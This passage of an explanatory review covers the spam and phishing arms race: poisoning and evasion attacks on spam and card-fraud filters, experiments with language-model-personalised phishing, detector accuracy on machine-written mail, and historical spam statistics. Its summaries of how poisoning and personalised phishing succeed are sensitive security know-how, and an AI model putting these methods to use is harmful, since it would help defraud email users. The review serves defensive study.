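| Maximum entropy, first good words | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy, best words | −99.9% | −0.15% |

Retraining stopped attacks that had made the old filters almost useless. This result somewhat overstates the defender's success, because Lowd and Meek chose how heavily to weight the new messages by checking what worked best on test data. More importantly, the spammers kept using the old list of 1,000 words after the filter had learned it. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

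Retraining also gives attackers some influence over the filter, because it learns partly from mail they send. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The defender correctly labels them as spam, but after the next retraining the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts marking legitimate mail as spam too. The attacker hopes the user will then switch the filter off.

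A few messages are enough because most words are rare. Suppose "agenda" appears in 1 of 4,000 spam messages and 60 of 6,000 good ones, so that it adds −3.69 to a message's log-odds in a naive Bayes filter. If the attacker gets 100 messages containing it into the training set, it appears in 101 of 4,100 spam messages and adds +0.90. The same 100 messages can do this to thousands of uncommon words at once. (SpamBayes combines its word scores by a different formula, but it starts from the same kind of counts.)

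When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort because the messages were so long. At 2%, they held about six times as much text as all the other mail combined. In another version, the attacker tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30% of the message's words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 messages tested.

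Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first trains small trial filters with and without each new message, and rejects a message that makes them clearly worse. It caught all the attack messages of the first kind and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect attacks on a single future message, since the harm doesn't show until that message arrives. The second defence resets the filter's thresholds after each retraining. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled nearly all real spam "unsure", so users still had to sort it themselves. Nelson and colleagues noted that attackers could adapt to checks on the size or wording of training mail, but deliberately did not test this.

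### Card-fraud detectors

Much less of this work has been done on card fraud, which Lunghi says researchers studying attacks on machine learning have largely ignored. One exception is a 2017 experiment by Zeager et al., who used real data and a logistic-regression detector to work out which strategy would get the most fraudulent payments through. They assumed that the fraudster would use that strategy from then on, and refitted the detector to catch it.

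Over several rounds, the retrained detector's AUC rose relative to that of an unchanged detector. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fraudulent payment a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It is a weak guide to what a bank would gain, because it covers every possible threshold and a bank can use only the few that produce very few false alarms. Another limitation is that the simulated fraudster behaved exactly as the detector's designers expected.

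In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) paid more attention to what a fraudster can change. A fraudster can choose the amount and timing of a payment, for instance, but the detector uses quantities calculated from them, such as a card's average spending. Their method follows each change through those calculations and trains the detector on the result. On real card data, Melo and colleagues found that the method could prevent a performance loss of about 30% under attack, but reduced performance by less than 7% when nobody attacked. If the two percentages are on the same scale, the method is worth using when the chance of an attack is above about one in five.

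Success rates for attacks can also mislead. Cartella et al. (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, tried three ways of disguising entries in a public data set on credit risk, and all three worked every time. When they tried disguised frauds on a fraud detector in commercial use, it accepted only 13.6%. The second test was harder partly because the researchers had not built the disguises against that detector. Fraudsters don't usually have a copy of the bank's detector either, so 13.6% is probably the better guide to a first attempt. At that rate, a fraudster who can keep trying would still succeed about once in every seven attempts. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) also found that disguises built against one type of card-fraud model remained effective against another.

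### Personalised phishing at a university

Language models have made it easy to write a different message to every target. In 2026 Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested the effect of such personalisation on 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing-awareness training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). Their software searched the web for each person's email address, and small open language models running on a single graphics card turned the results into a profile and then a message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised messages by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Other employees got a generic message, either a fake password reset written by people or a survey invitation written by a language model.

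| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues divide by messages sent, so they give the automated rate as 10.0%. They compare it with 3.9% for the generic messages combined. The rate for handwritten messages comes from only 99 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 17% to 34%.

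The comparison of 10.0% with 3.9% overstates the effect of personalisation, because only people with some public information online could get a personalised message, while most of the generic messages went to people without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 who received one, 32 (5.9%) clicked. Among comparable people, automated personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The third of targets with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, possibly because the models wrote vaguer messages when they had more material.

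An automated message cost about $0.03, or $0.30 per click. Getting one click with handwritten messages took about 29 minutes of skilled work, or over $14 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Generic spam may cost even less per click than automated personalised messages, because sending it costs almost nothing. Personalisation therefore pays mainly when the attacker has a limited list of targets, such as the staff of one institution.

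Real attackers would probably get more clicks than the experiment did, because the university had warned its staff a week before the messages started, and because ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial than the models used in the experiment. But people who click may still not give away their passwords.

The university exempted the sending server from filtering, so the click rates don't show how many of the messages a deployed filter would have stopped. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages when exposed to them, but the campaign was new to the filter. They point out that the messages came from a short list of invented senders, so a defender who knew about the campaign could have blocked it by sender name. They didn't test a filter that learns from the first complaints.

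### Detectors on machine-written phishing

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors, five academic and five industrial, without retraining them. They scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on machine-written mail than on mail written by people. The best detector, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues warn that part of the drop may be due to the two kinds of mail coming from different collections.

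They also compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages, which removes that problem. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mostly replaced words with synonyms, but 0.46 when a language model could rephrase more freely. Another detector, ScamLLM, fell from 0.57 to 0.01, while the long-established filter SpamAssassin improved from 0.23 to 0.42. After free rewriting, the messages that the best academic detector and the best industrial one missed were over 30 percentage points less likely to ask openly for a login or for information than the messages they caught. Both detectors seem to have relied on the usual wording of phishing, which a language model can change without changing what the attacker wants.

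The language model used to write the phishing also mattered. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while XGBoost, a detector based on writing style, caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's overall score on that mail was only 0.20, probably because it also flagged a lot of legitimate mail. Each detector ran at its own settings, so the two can't be compared at a common false-positive rate.

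Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, used language models as the detectors. They generated six new versions of each of 3,300 real emails and asked two models to sort all 23,100 messages into phishing, spam and valid mail. Neither model had any special training for the task. The rewritten messages lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did as well on them as on the originals or up to two percentage points better. With only the subject and body to go on, the two made very different mistakes:

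| Detector | Phishing called valid | Valid mail called phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1,190 | 29 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 33 | 398 |

Gemini missed far fewer phishing messages than Qwen (33 versus 1,190) but wrongly flagged more valid ones (398 versus 29). Qwen is the better choice if wrongly flagging a valid message is more than about 3.1 times as bad as passing a phishing message. Valid mail makes up a much larger share of most inboxes than it did of this test, so false positives matter even more there.

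Giving Gemini the sender, links and attachment names as well reduced both types of error, to 13 and 215, so the extra details improved detection rather than just shifting the threshold. The gain may be smaller on real mail, because a language model had invented many of those details, following a rule that phishing messages got look-alike web addresses.

There is less evidence on how well detectors recover after retraining. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, cite a test in which training on altered messages raised a phishing detector's F-measure from 86.2% to 91.7%, but they give no false-positive rate. Their own detector corrects misspellings and separates words that phishers have run together. They trained it on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested it on phishing from 2015 to 2024, with an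 accuracy of 94.26% and an F-measure of 84.39%. The test had 4,491 phishing and 22,458 legitimate messages, so those figures imply that the detector caught about 93% of the phishing and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate mail, roughly a hundred times the false-positive rate Google has published for Gmail.

Recovering by retraining may well be harder against a language model than it was in Lowd and Meek's experiment. Their spammers only added words, so a retrained filter could still find the words that gave the spam away. A language model can remove those words. But rewriting the text doesn't hide the sending server or a link's destination, so a defender can still retrain on those.

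### Why the side that moves last looks stronger

The earlier filter catches 90% of spam when it is tuned to the spammers' current tactic and 40% otherwise. An experimenter who freezes the filter and lets the spammers adapt will therefore measure 40%, while one who freezes the spammers' tactic and lets the defender retrain will measure 90%. Both results are correct, but neither is the long-run average, which is 65% if the two sides adapt equally fast. Each experiment favors the side that moves last, because that side can choose its best reply and the experiment ends before the opponent can respond.

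Lowd and Meek's experiment measured both halves of a cycle, the attack and the retraining. The simpler attack on the naive Bayes filter got 62.5% of previously blocked spam through until the defender retrained, and almost none afterwards. The average share that gets through over time is 62.5% multiplied by the fraction of the time that the spammers are ahead. If they need nine days to find new words and the defender needs one day to retrain, that average is about 6%. With those times reversed, it is about 56%. The experiment didn't measure how long each side takes or whether a second list of words would work as well as the first, so its results are consistent with either outcome.

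Experiments of this kind are good for showing that an attack or defence is possible and for measuring what it requires, such as about 3,000 test messages to find a list of good words, or three cents to produce a personalised email. These requirements can change as soon as the other side reacts. Czybik and colleagues paid three cents for each email, and the university's filter almost never caught one, but a later attacker might also have to pay for new senders every few days.

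Experiments with repeated rounds, like those of Dalvi et al. and Zeager et al., come closer to a real contest. But the attacker can still use only the moves the researchers allow, whereas a real phisher whose emails are blocked can call people instead.

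## What archives of old spam show about the rise and fall of tactics

Archives of old spam record what spammers actually sent while spammers and filter makers were free to respond to each other, unlike experiments, in which researchers decide which side acts and when. Bruce Guenter has collected one such archive since 1998 using spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence, so whatever arrives is spam. Past versions of SpamAssassin, a widely used free and open-source filter, also remain available for download.

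### Running old filters on old spam

For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million messages that the traps had collected between March 1998 and February 2010.

SpamAssassin relies heavily on rules that each look for one sign of spam, such as common misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule has a score, and the filter labels a message as spam if the total score of the rules it matches exceeds a threshold, usually 5. Guerra and colleagues used only the rules that examine the message itself, and switched off the blacklist checks because old copies of the blacklists were not always available. Their results therefore show how well these rules fitted the spam of each period, and a complete installation would probably have caught more.

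The developers replaced rules quickly:

| Release | Date | Rules | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

Including the first set, the developers put in 1,743 rules over these releases, of which 475 remained in 2009.

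### How fast the rules lost their force

For each filter release, Guerra and colleagues counted how many of its new rules an average message matched in each year. For five of the six releases, the number fell after the release date. The exception was the 2009 release, for which they had only about eight months of later spam. The rules from 2002 lasted longest. Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter can detect their tricks and rely on them less.

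Some of this decline would have happened even if no spammer had looked at SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for the spam they see at the time, so the rules fit that spam best, and campaigns also end for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett cites the "Nigerian money" fraud, in which the sender asks for help moving a fortune out of a bank in Nigeria. Spam of that type declined quickly after police arrested the people responsible, although imitators kept variants going. On a graph, that drop would look much like one caused by filters.

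Following a single rule with a known history avoids part of this problem. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), by SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, follows a rule that looked for an unusual format in the marker separating the parts of a message. The rule matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. Spammers could read it in the project's public code from May 2004, and users received it in September. It worked about as well in September as in May, then declined slowly, and was still catching a good portion of spam a year after publication. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated bulk-mail software and couldn't get updates, or that they cared more about the filters at a large provider like AOL. He picked this rule to show that some rules last, so it isn't typical, but it shows that spammers could take many months to drop a trick after a rule against it became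 public.

Spam changed much faster after the release of January 2007. Guerra and colleagues also identified the best match for each message, meaning the release with the most rules that the message matched. The 2007 release was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for under 30% of the spam from 2007. Releases with more rules have an advantage in this comparison, but they got similar results using total scores, and the number of rules in a release can't explain why its share dropped from one year to the next. The spam of 2006 seems to have been unusual, since the 2009 release was the best match for the years on either side. The security company Kaspersky described 2006 as a year distinguished by the use of graphics in spam. That may be what made it unusual, though Guerra and colleagues do not identify a reason.

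### Tricks that died out and tricks that survived

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb used one SpamAssassin release to track individual tricks through archived spam. They borrowed two terms from biology. Extinction means that a trick declines to zero or nearly zero during the study period, and coexistence means that spammers keep using it even though filters detect it.

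Their example of extinction is HTML obfuscation. The spammer inserts an invisible comment or a meaningless formatting tag in the middle of a word, which breaks up the word for a simple filter but leaves it whole on the reader's screen. The trick spread in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. Pu and Webb attribute the decline to filters, and Guerra and colleagues agree, because SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in the June 2004 release. But the decline had begun about six months before that. Other filters may have countered the trick earlier. Fawcett wrote in 2003 that some of them already removed the meaningless tags before analyzing a message and counted them as further evidence of spam.

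One example of coexistence is the use of characters in the subject line that the email standard doesn't allow there. After SpamAssassin added a rule against them in 2003, the trick became slightly less common and then more common than before. It didn't decline again until after 2008. Guerra and colleagues suspect that some outside condition kept it going, but they don't say what.

They then made the same before-and-after comparison for many other rules. Most signs of spam became rarer once a release could detect them, but some became more common:

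| Sign of spam | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message ID that imitates Microsoft Outlook's | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject entirely in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
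| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

The signs that disappeared were mostly ones that spammers could easily give up, such as writing in capitals. Five of the ten surviving signs that Guerra and colleagues list concern the way the sending computer introduces itself, and in these years spammers were moving to networks of infected home computers. Spammers who depended on those machines may have found these signs harder to remove, or may have decided that removing them wasn't worth the trouble. This would fit Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' result that a detector holds up better when disguise is difficult. But the listed signs are the extreme cases, and a sign can also become more common because one spammer who never bothered to hide it is doing well.

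In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study with 169,274 messages from a private mail server and a service for about 3,000 school users in South Africa.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% of tests | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex (large fluctuations or a mixture) | 39% | 18% |

The agreement on extinction is weaker evidence than it appears. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman made their own, which count a trick as extinct even if it had hardly ever appeared. They also used a later version of SpamAssassin, which kept only 383 of the previous version's 795 tests, so the two studies were largely measuring different tricks.

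### A style that came back

The model in which spammers drop the word "meeting" and later return to it predicts that old tricks will regain their value. Guerra and colleagues may have observed this. After falling in 2007, the share of spam for which the 2007 release was the best match rose again in 2010. They suggest that spammers had realised that the 2009 release was bad at detecting the style of 2006 and had gone back to that style. This is plausible because the 2009 release had dropped 253 rules, and Bolton and Hand had argued against discarding old detectors because of this danger. The evidence is thin, however, because the archive ends in February 2010, so the rise rests on two months of spam, and nobody has identified the trick or shown that spammers returned to it on purpose.

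Old styles also persisted. The 2009 release was the best match for 60% of the spam in early 2010, the 2007 release for over 15%, and still older releases for the rest. Guerra and colleagues think this is because some spammers adopt new tricks early, while others rely on old software or still believe in their old methods. Most of the game-theoretic models have a single spammer who changes all his mail at once. With many spammers, old tricks should fade slowly, as Mason's rule did, and a filter that concentrates on the newest tricks could start letting old ones through. Guerra and colleagues recommend combining old and new filters for this reason.

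They also sorted the messages by which releases had recognised them as spam. The largest group, 41% of the archive, was "classical" spam, such as undisguised advertisements for pills. Even the 2002 release caught 57% of it. The next group, 36% of the archive, had become the most common kind by about 2004. The rules of June 2004 caught 2% of it, those of 2005 caught 22%, and those of January 2007 caught practically all of it. So the rules took two or three years to catch up with the most common kind of spam. New rules generally appeared only once a kind of spam exceeded 10% of the total, so the rule writers seem to have worked roughly in order of volume, and a spammer who kept volume low could hope to escape new rules.

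This second group persisted after the filters caught up with it. Three years later it still made up almost half of the spam arriving at the traps, though the two newest releases each caught about 99% or more of it. Perhaps those spammers were reaching people with worse filters, or perhaps sending was so cheap that the remaining 1% was enough.

### How much of spam changes at all

Terry Sullivan, in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004), argued that people had exaggerated how fast spam changes. He used spam collected by Thomas Juntunen, who had saved everything he received since late 2000, some 12,000 messages, and run it through SpamAssassin. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan analysed 2,500 messages with principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combined ones that keep most of the differences between messages. One combined measurement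 held 70% of the information and did not change over time, while a second held 16% and did change.

This is compatible with the turnover of rules. The 70% means that most of the differences between messages were of a kind found at any time, not that 70% of spam stayed the same. In any year, an advertisement for a loan differs from one for pornography, probably by more than a loan advertisement from 2001 differs from one from 2003. A spammer may need to change only a few features to get a message under the threshold, and by Sullivan's measure that is a very small change. Fawcett found a similar pattern in the vocabulary of spam in 2002. Words like "free" and "click" kept recurring and "christmas" appeared late in the year, while the words of particular frauds appeared in a burst and then disappeared.

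Sullivan's figure may also somewhat understate change, because he used one person's mail and a single release of the filter. A single release has rules only for tricks that its developers still think worth catching, so it can miss tricks that spammers have already abandoned or that nobody has noticed yet.

### Spam written with language models

Spammers' adoption of language models is the most recent large change that archives record. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) studies this change using text detectors, though nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given message. Almost no email text came from a language model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a detector that flags an earlier message as machine-written is almost certainly wrong. The share of earlier messages it flags therefore gives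 its false-positive rate. Hao and colleagues also had language models write emails and checked how many the detectors recognised.

With both rates, one can correct the raw count:

share written by models = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 1% of the old mail, 90% of the mail known to be machine-written and 46% of this month's spam. The estimated share of this month's spam that is machine-written is (46 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 51%. If the false-positive rate is close to zero, the raw count is a safe minimum, because the detector misses some machine-written mail and wrongly flags almost no other mail.

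Hao and colleagues applied three detectors to hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. All three showed a steady rise in the share written with language models after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that by April 2025 this share was at least about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee, such as a finance director, to transfer money. The estimates assume that the detectors' false-positive rate has not changed since 2022. If people have since begun to write more like ChatGPT, or if spammers have changed their templates for some other reason, the true shares could be lower.

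Language models seem to have changed the wording of spam more than its methods. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* describes the machine-written messages as more formal and sophisticated than those written by people, with fewer grammatical errors, but about as urgent. Hao and colleagues also found several versions of the same message in different words. Barracuda takes this as a sign that attackers are testing which wording works best, as marketers do, but an archive of messages can't show whether anybody compared the results. Spammers were randomising their text long before they had language models, simply so that filters couldn't recognise identical copies.

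### Spam sent, caught and delivered

Archives show that tactics rise and fall, sometimes within a year, but they don't show how much spam reached people. Guenter's traps collect whatever spammers send to them, and Barracuda's collection holds only what Barracuda caught. Caught spam can differ greatly from the spam that gets through. Suppose language models write half of all spam, and a filter catches 95% of that half but 99% of the spam written by people. Language models then wrote 49% of the spam in the filter's archive and 83% of the spam in people's inboxes. If the filter were equally good at catching both kinds, both figures would be 50%. A share of about half in the archive could therefore mean that machine-written spam is five times as likely to get through, or that it has no advantage.

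Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, later examined messages that had got past filters and been reported by its users. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) found signs of AI in fewer than 5% of these messages in each of the first eleven months of 2025. The share then rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, and was 40% in January 2026. The low figures can't be compared directly with Barracuda's 51% to show that filters were catching most machine-written mail until the end of 2025, because Hoxhunt counted phishing rather than all spam and looked for superficial signs, such as emojis, rounded buttons and tidy labels in the hidden code. A plain message written by a language model would have none of these signs, except perhaps polished grammar. The November sample was also smaller than the later two. The jump in December looks more like the result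 of a few large campaigns with similar templates than of half of all phishers adopting AI within a month.

Another estimate for 2025 is far higher, at 83%. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) attributes it to the software company Kaseya, which took it from other industry research. Estimates for the same year range from under 5% to 83%, so the companies can hardly be measuring the same thing.

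There is only a little direct evidence on whether filters kept up. A student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, found that the filter's effectiveness did not change substantially over two years while both it and spam evolved. In *Spam Cycles*, a help page that gives no figures, McMaster University tells its email users to expect more spam in their inboxes as spammers learn what the filter looks for, and less when its rules are updated, in fairly regular cycles. The two accounts are compatible, as the earlier example of spammers with two tactics showed.

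## How much spam is sent and how much reaches people

Spam traps hold only spam, so they can't show what share of email is spam. Kaspersky estimates this share every year from what its laboratory and its customers' filters encounter. By its estimates, spam made up 85.2% of email in 2009, the peak year, and 44.99% in 2025. By mail providers' own figures, spam in people's inboxes fell much more steeply. Losses to frauds that arrive by message did not fall with it.

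### Kaspersky's figures since 2009

The table ends with Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. The last column converts each share into spam messages per 100 legitimate ones.

| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam per 100 legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85.2% | 576 |
| 2010 | 82.2% | 462 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 407 |
| 2012 | 72.1% | 258 |
| 2013 | 69.6% | 229 |
| 2014 | 66.8% | 201 |
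| 2015 | 55.3% | 124 |
| 2016 | 58.3% | 140 |
| 2017 | 56.6% | 131 |
| 2018 | 52.5% | 110 |
| 2019 | 56.5% | 130 |
| 2020 | 50.4% | 101 |
| 2021 | 45.6% | 84 |
| 2022 | 48.6% | 95 |
| 2023 | 45.6% | 84 |
| 2024 | 47.3% | 90 |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 82 |

Spam's share of email understates how far spam has fallen relative to legitimate mail. Between 2010 and 2025 the share dropped by a little under half, but the number of spam messages per 100 legitimate ones dropped by 82%. When the share is high, even a small change in it represents a lot of mail. In March 2012 it fell by 3.5 percentage points, which Kaspersky equated to 20% less spam.

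Most of the decline came in three steps, in 2012, in 2015 and between 2019 and 2021. Since 2021 the annual share has stayed between 45% and 49%, so it counts as a stable outcome in the sense defined earlier. It has alternately risen and fallen from year to year, but these changes are small compared with those within a year. In 2025, for example, the share was about 43.5% until the autumn and then reached 52.87% in November.

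Spammers began using language models during these years, but the yearly share of spam did not rise. That isn't very surprising, because writing was never a large part of the cost of spam when a spammer could write a message once and send it a million times.

### What the percentage leaves out

Spam's share of email can fall because spammers send less or because everybody else sends more. *Security Week 08*, a commentary on Kaspersky's figures for 2020, suggests that the share fell that year because people working from home sent more legitimate mail. A 28% increase in legitimate mail would explain the whole drop, even if spammers sent as much as before. The entire decline since 2010 is harder to explain this way, because legitimate mail would have had to grow about 5.6 times.

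Providers sometimes report spam volumes that don't match Kaspersky's yearly figures well. In techrdr's *AI arms race*, the head of email security at the mail providers GMX and mail.com says spam increased 25% in a single year. If legitimate mail had stayed constant, that would have raised spam's share of email from 45.6% to about 51%, and Kaspersky has not recorded a yearly rise that large since 2009. Either legitimate mail grew too, or GMX's customers get different spam from Kaspersky's customers.

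Kaspersky's spam figures depend heavily on who its customers are. It has described its 2024 figure as the share of spam in corporate mailboxes, which may differ from the share in personal ones. In December 2025 spam was 51.8% of mail worldwide but only 36.5% in the Russian part of the internet. Kaspersky's global average could therefore change if it gained or lost customers in one country, even if spammers' behavior stayed the same.

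The definition of spam is also imprecise. In its report for 2013, Kaspersky described a growing "gray" zone of company newsletters. A company sends these from its own servers, with a working unsubscribe link, to its real subscribers and to millions of addresses it has bought, so the same newsletter is legitimate mail for some recipients and spam for others. Kaspersky gave the growth of gray mail as one of two reasons for the 11.5-point fall in 2015, the largest in the series. The other reason was that advertisers were moving to legal channels, but most of the drop came between January and April, which seems too fast for a gradual migration. Some of the drop may reflect unwanted mail that Kaspersky didn't count as spam.

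Finally, spam's share of email counts every message equally, however harmful it is. In 2025 the share fell by 2.3 percentage points, while the number of malicious attachments that Kaspersky blocked rose by 15%.

### What reaches the inbox

Google's own count put spam at about 1% of the mail in Gmail inboxes in 2012. *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* (Somanchi, 2015), written by a Gmail product manager, put the figure for the average inbox below 0.1%. Google also said that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder, according to VentureBeat's *Google launches Gmail Postmaster Tools*.

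Kaspersky's series gives a rough idea of how much of this tenfold improvement came from the filter. In 2012 about 258 spam messages arrived for every 100 legitimate ones, and about one got through, so the filter missed 0.4%. In 2015 about 124 arrived and at most 0.1 got through, so it missed 0.08%. Spam reaching the inbox therefore fell by a factor of two because less was arriving and by a factor of almost five because the filter was better. (This assumes that Gmail's incoming mail resembled Kaspersky's.)

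Google has since said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At the 2025 ratio, spam would then make up at most 0.08% of the mail in inboxes, about the same as in 2015.

All of these are the operator's own numbers, and an operator can count a miss only if it is recognised, usually by a user who presses the "spam" button, an analyst or a later version of the filter. If people recognise only a third of the spam in their inboxes, the true rate is three times the reported one. The error is probably largest for the most harmful messages, since a fake invoice that the recipient believes and pays is counted as legitimate mail. People also report newsletters they once signed up for, which inflates the reported rate.

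Microsoft's published rates for organisations that use its Defender filter are lower still, at 0.003% for malicious mail missed and 0.001% for clean mail wrongly blocked, according to Redmondmag's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025).

An independent test avoids the problem of recognition, because the testers know in advance what each message is. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) covers a test over two weeks in May 2026, in which Microsoft 365's basic filter let these messages into the inbox:

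| Type of message | Sent | Reached the inbox | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 25,610 | 108 | 0.42% |
| Phishing | 3,704 | 0 | 0% |
| Malware | 234 | 6 | 2.6% |

With 82 spam messages arriving per 100 legitimate ones, a filter that missed 0.42% of spam would leave an inbox in which about 0.3% of messages were spam. That is worse than Gmail's figure for 2015 and better than its figure for 2012. Virus Bulletin ran Microsoft's filter only as a baseline for testing add-on products, without Defender's extra protection, so the result isn't an assessment of Microsoft's filtering as a whole. The test also provides little evidence about fraud aimed at one company, because its spam came from feeds, which mostly carry bulk mail.

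Microsoft's competitors report much worse results for its filters. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* compares the two companies' filters at 696 organisations. In the median case, 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft, and Microsoft missed 408 advanced threats a year per 1,000 users. That count could be consistent with Microsoft's miss rate of 0.003% if the rate is a share of all mail, which Redmondmag doesn't specify. The 408 threats work out at about 0.4 per user per year, which is 0.003% of the mail for a user who receives 12,500 emails a year, or 50 per working day.

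The companies would still disagree about how much a second filter helps. In Microsoft's own benchmark of June 2026, as Portal ERP summarises it, add-on filters from other companies improved the detection of malicious mail by an average of only 0.13% and of spam by 0.28%. Each company is testing a rival's product and decides what counts as a threat.

The companies also need to decide when a message counts as delivered, because Microsoft can remove a message from the inbox after it arrives. Proofpoint found that Microsoft took a median of 41.7 minutes to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked. Whether a message does harm in that time depends on how soon the recipient reads and acts on it. In an earlier benchmark, Microsoft did not count a threat as missed by a competitor's gateway if the gateway removed it shortly after delivery. By 2026, Microsoft counted as missed any threat that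 the gateway had not detected before delivery.

Defenders made a large improvement against ordinary bulk spam between 2012 and 2015 and seem to have kept it. The operators' figures are not enough to determine whether the same is true of targeted fraud.

### Why spammers sent less

In its report for 2012, Kaspersky called better protection the main reason for the decline. Almost every mail system had a filter by then, and the filters typically caught at least 98% of spam. Kaspersky sells filters, so it has an interest in this explanation, but it also compared the cost of advertising through spam and on Facebook. Sending a million spam messages cost about $150, and each click cost the advertiser at least $4.45, compared with $0.10 on Facebook.

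Those prices imply about 34 clicks per million messages. If the filter catches 98%, 20,000 messages arrive, and about one in 600 recipients clicks. If the filter improves to 99.9%, only 1,000 arrive, and at the same response rate a click costs about $89. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of filters from that of cheap legal advertising. Filters raised the price of reaching a customer by spam, and legal channels gave honest advertisers an alternative.

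Legitimate advertisers did move away from spam. Travel offers once made up 5% to 10% of spam, and all of them came from real businesses. By 2013, Kaspersky was finding few such offers and many fake booking confirmations that carried malware. It also found that online shops that had previously used spam were advertising on Facebook. Fraudsters and sellers of counterfeit pills can't move to legal advertising so easily, and may respond to better filters by sending more spam. In 2014, Kaspersky saw fraudsters who promoted worthless shares make up for outdated tricks by sending hundreds of millions of messages.

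Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2016* suggested that the decline in spam's share of email might be over, because nearly all the advertisers who could stop using spam had done so. But the share fell by almost 13 more percentage points over the next five years. Either many legitimate advertisers were still using spam in 2016, or something else also lowered the share, perhaps growth in legitimate mail.

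Police and security companies also shut down several networks of infected computers in 2010 and 2011. The immediate effect on spam was large but didn't last. Kaspersky's *New Rules of Play for Spammers in the Second Quarter of 2011* (2011) put spam's share of email for that quarter at 82.5%, slightly above the average for 2010.

### How the filters improved

Google (2013) credited users' feedback for Gmail's ability to filter "well over 99%" of incoming spam. At a large provider, one user's report helps protect all the others. Pooling reports this way is very effective against bulk spam but of little use against a message written for one company. Suppose one recipient in 200 reports a message and the filter blocks it after 50 reports. Blocking then starts after about 10,000 deliveries, which stops 99% of a campaign of a million messages. A campaign of 500 messages would draw only two or three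 reports, too few to trigger blocking.

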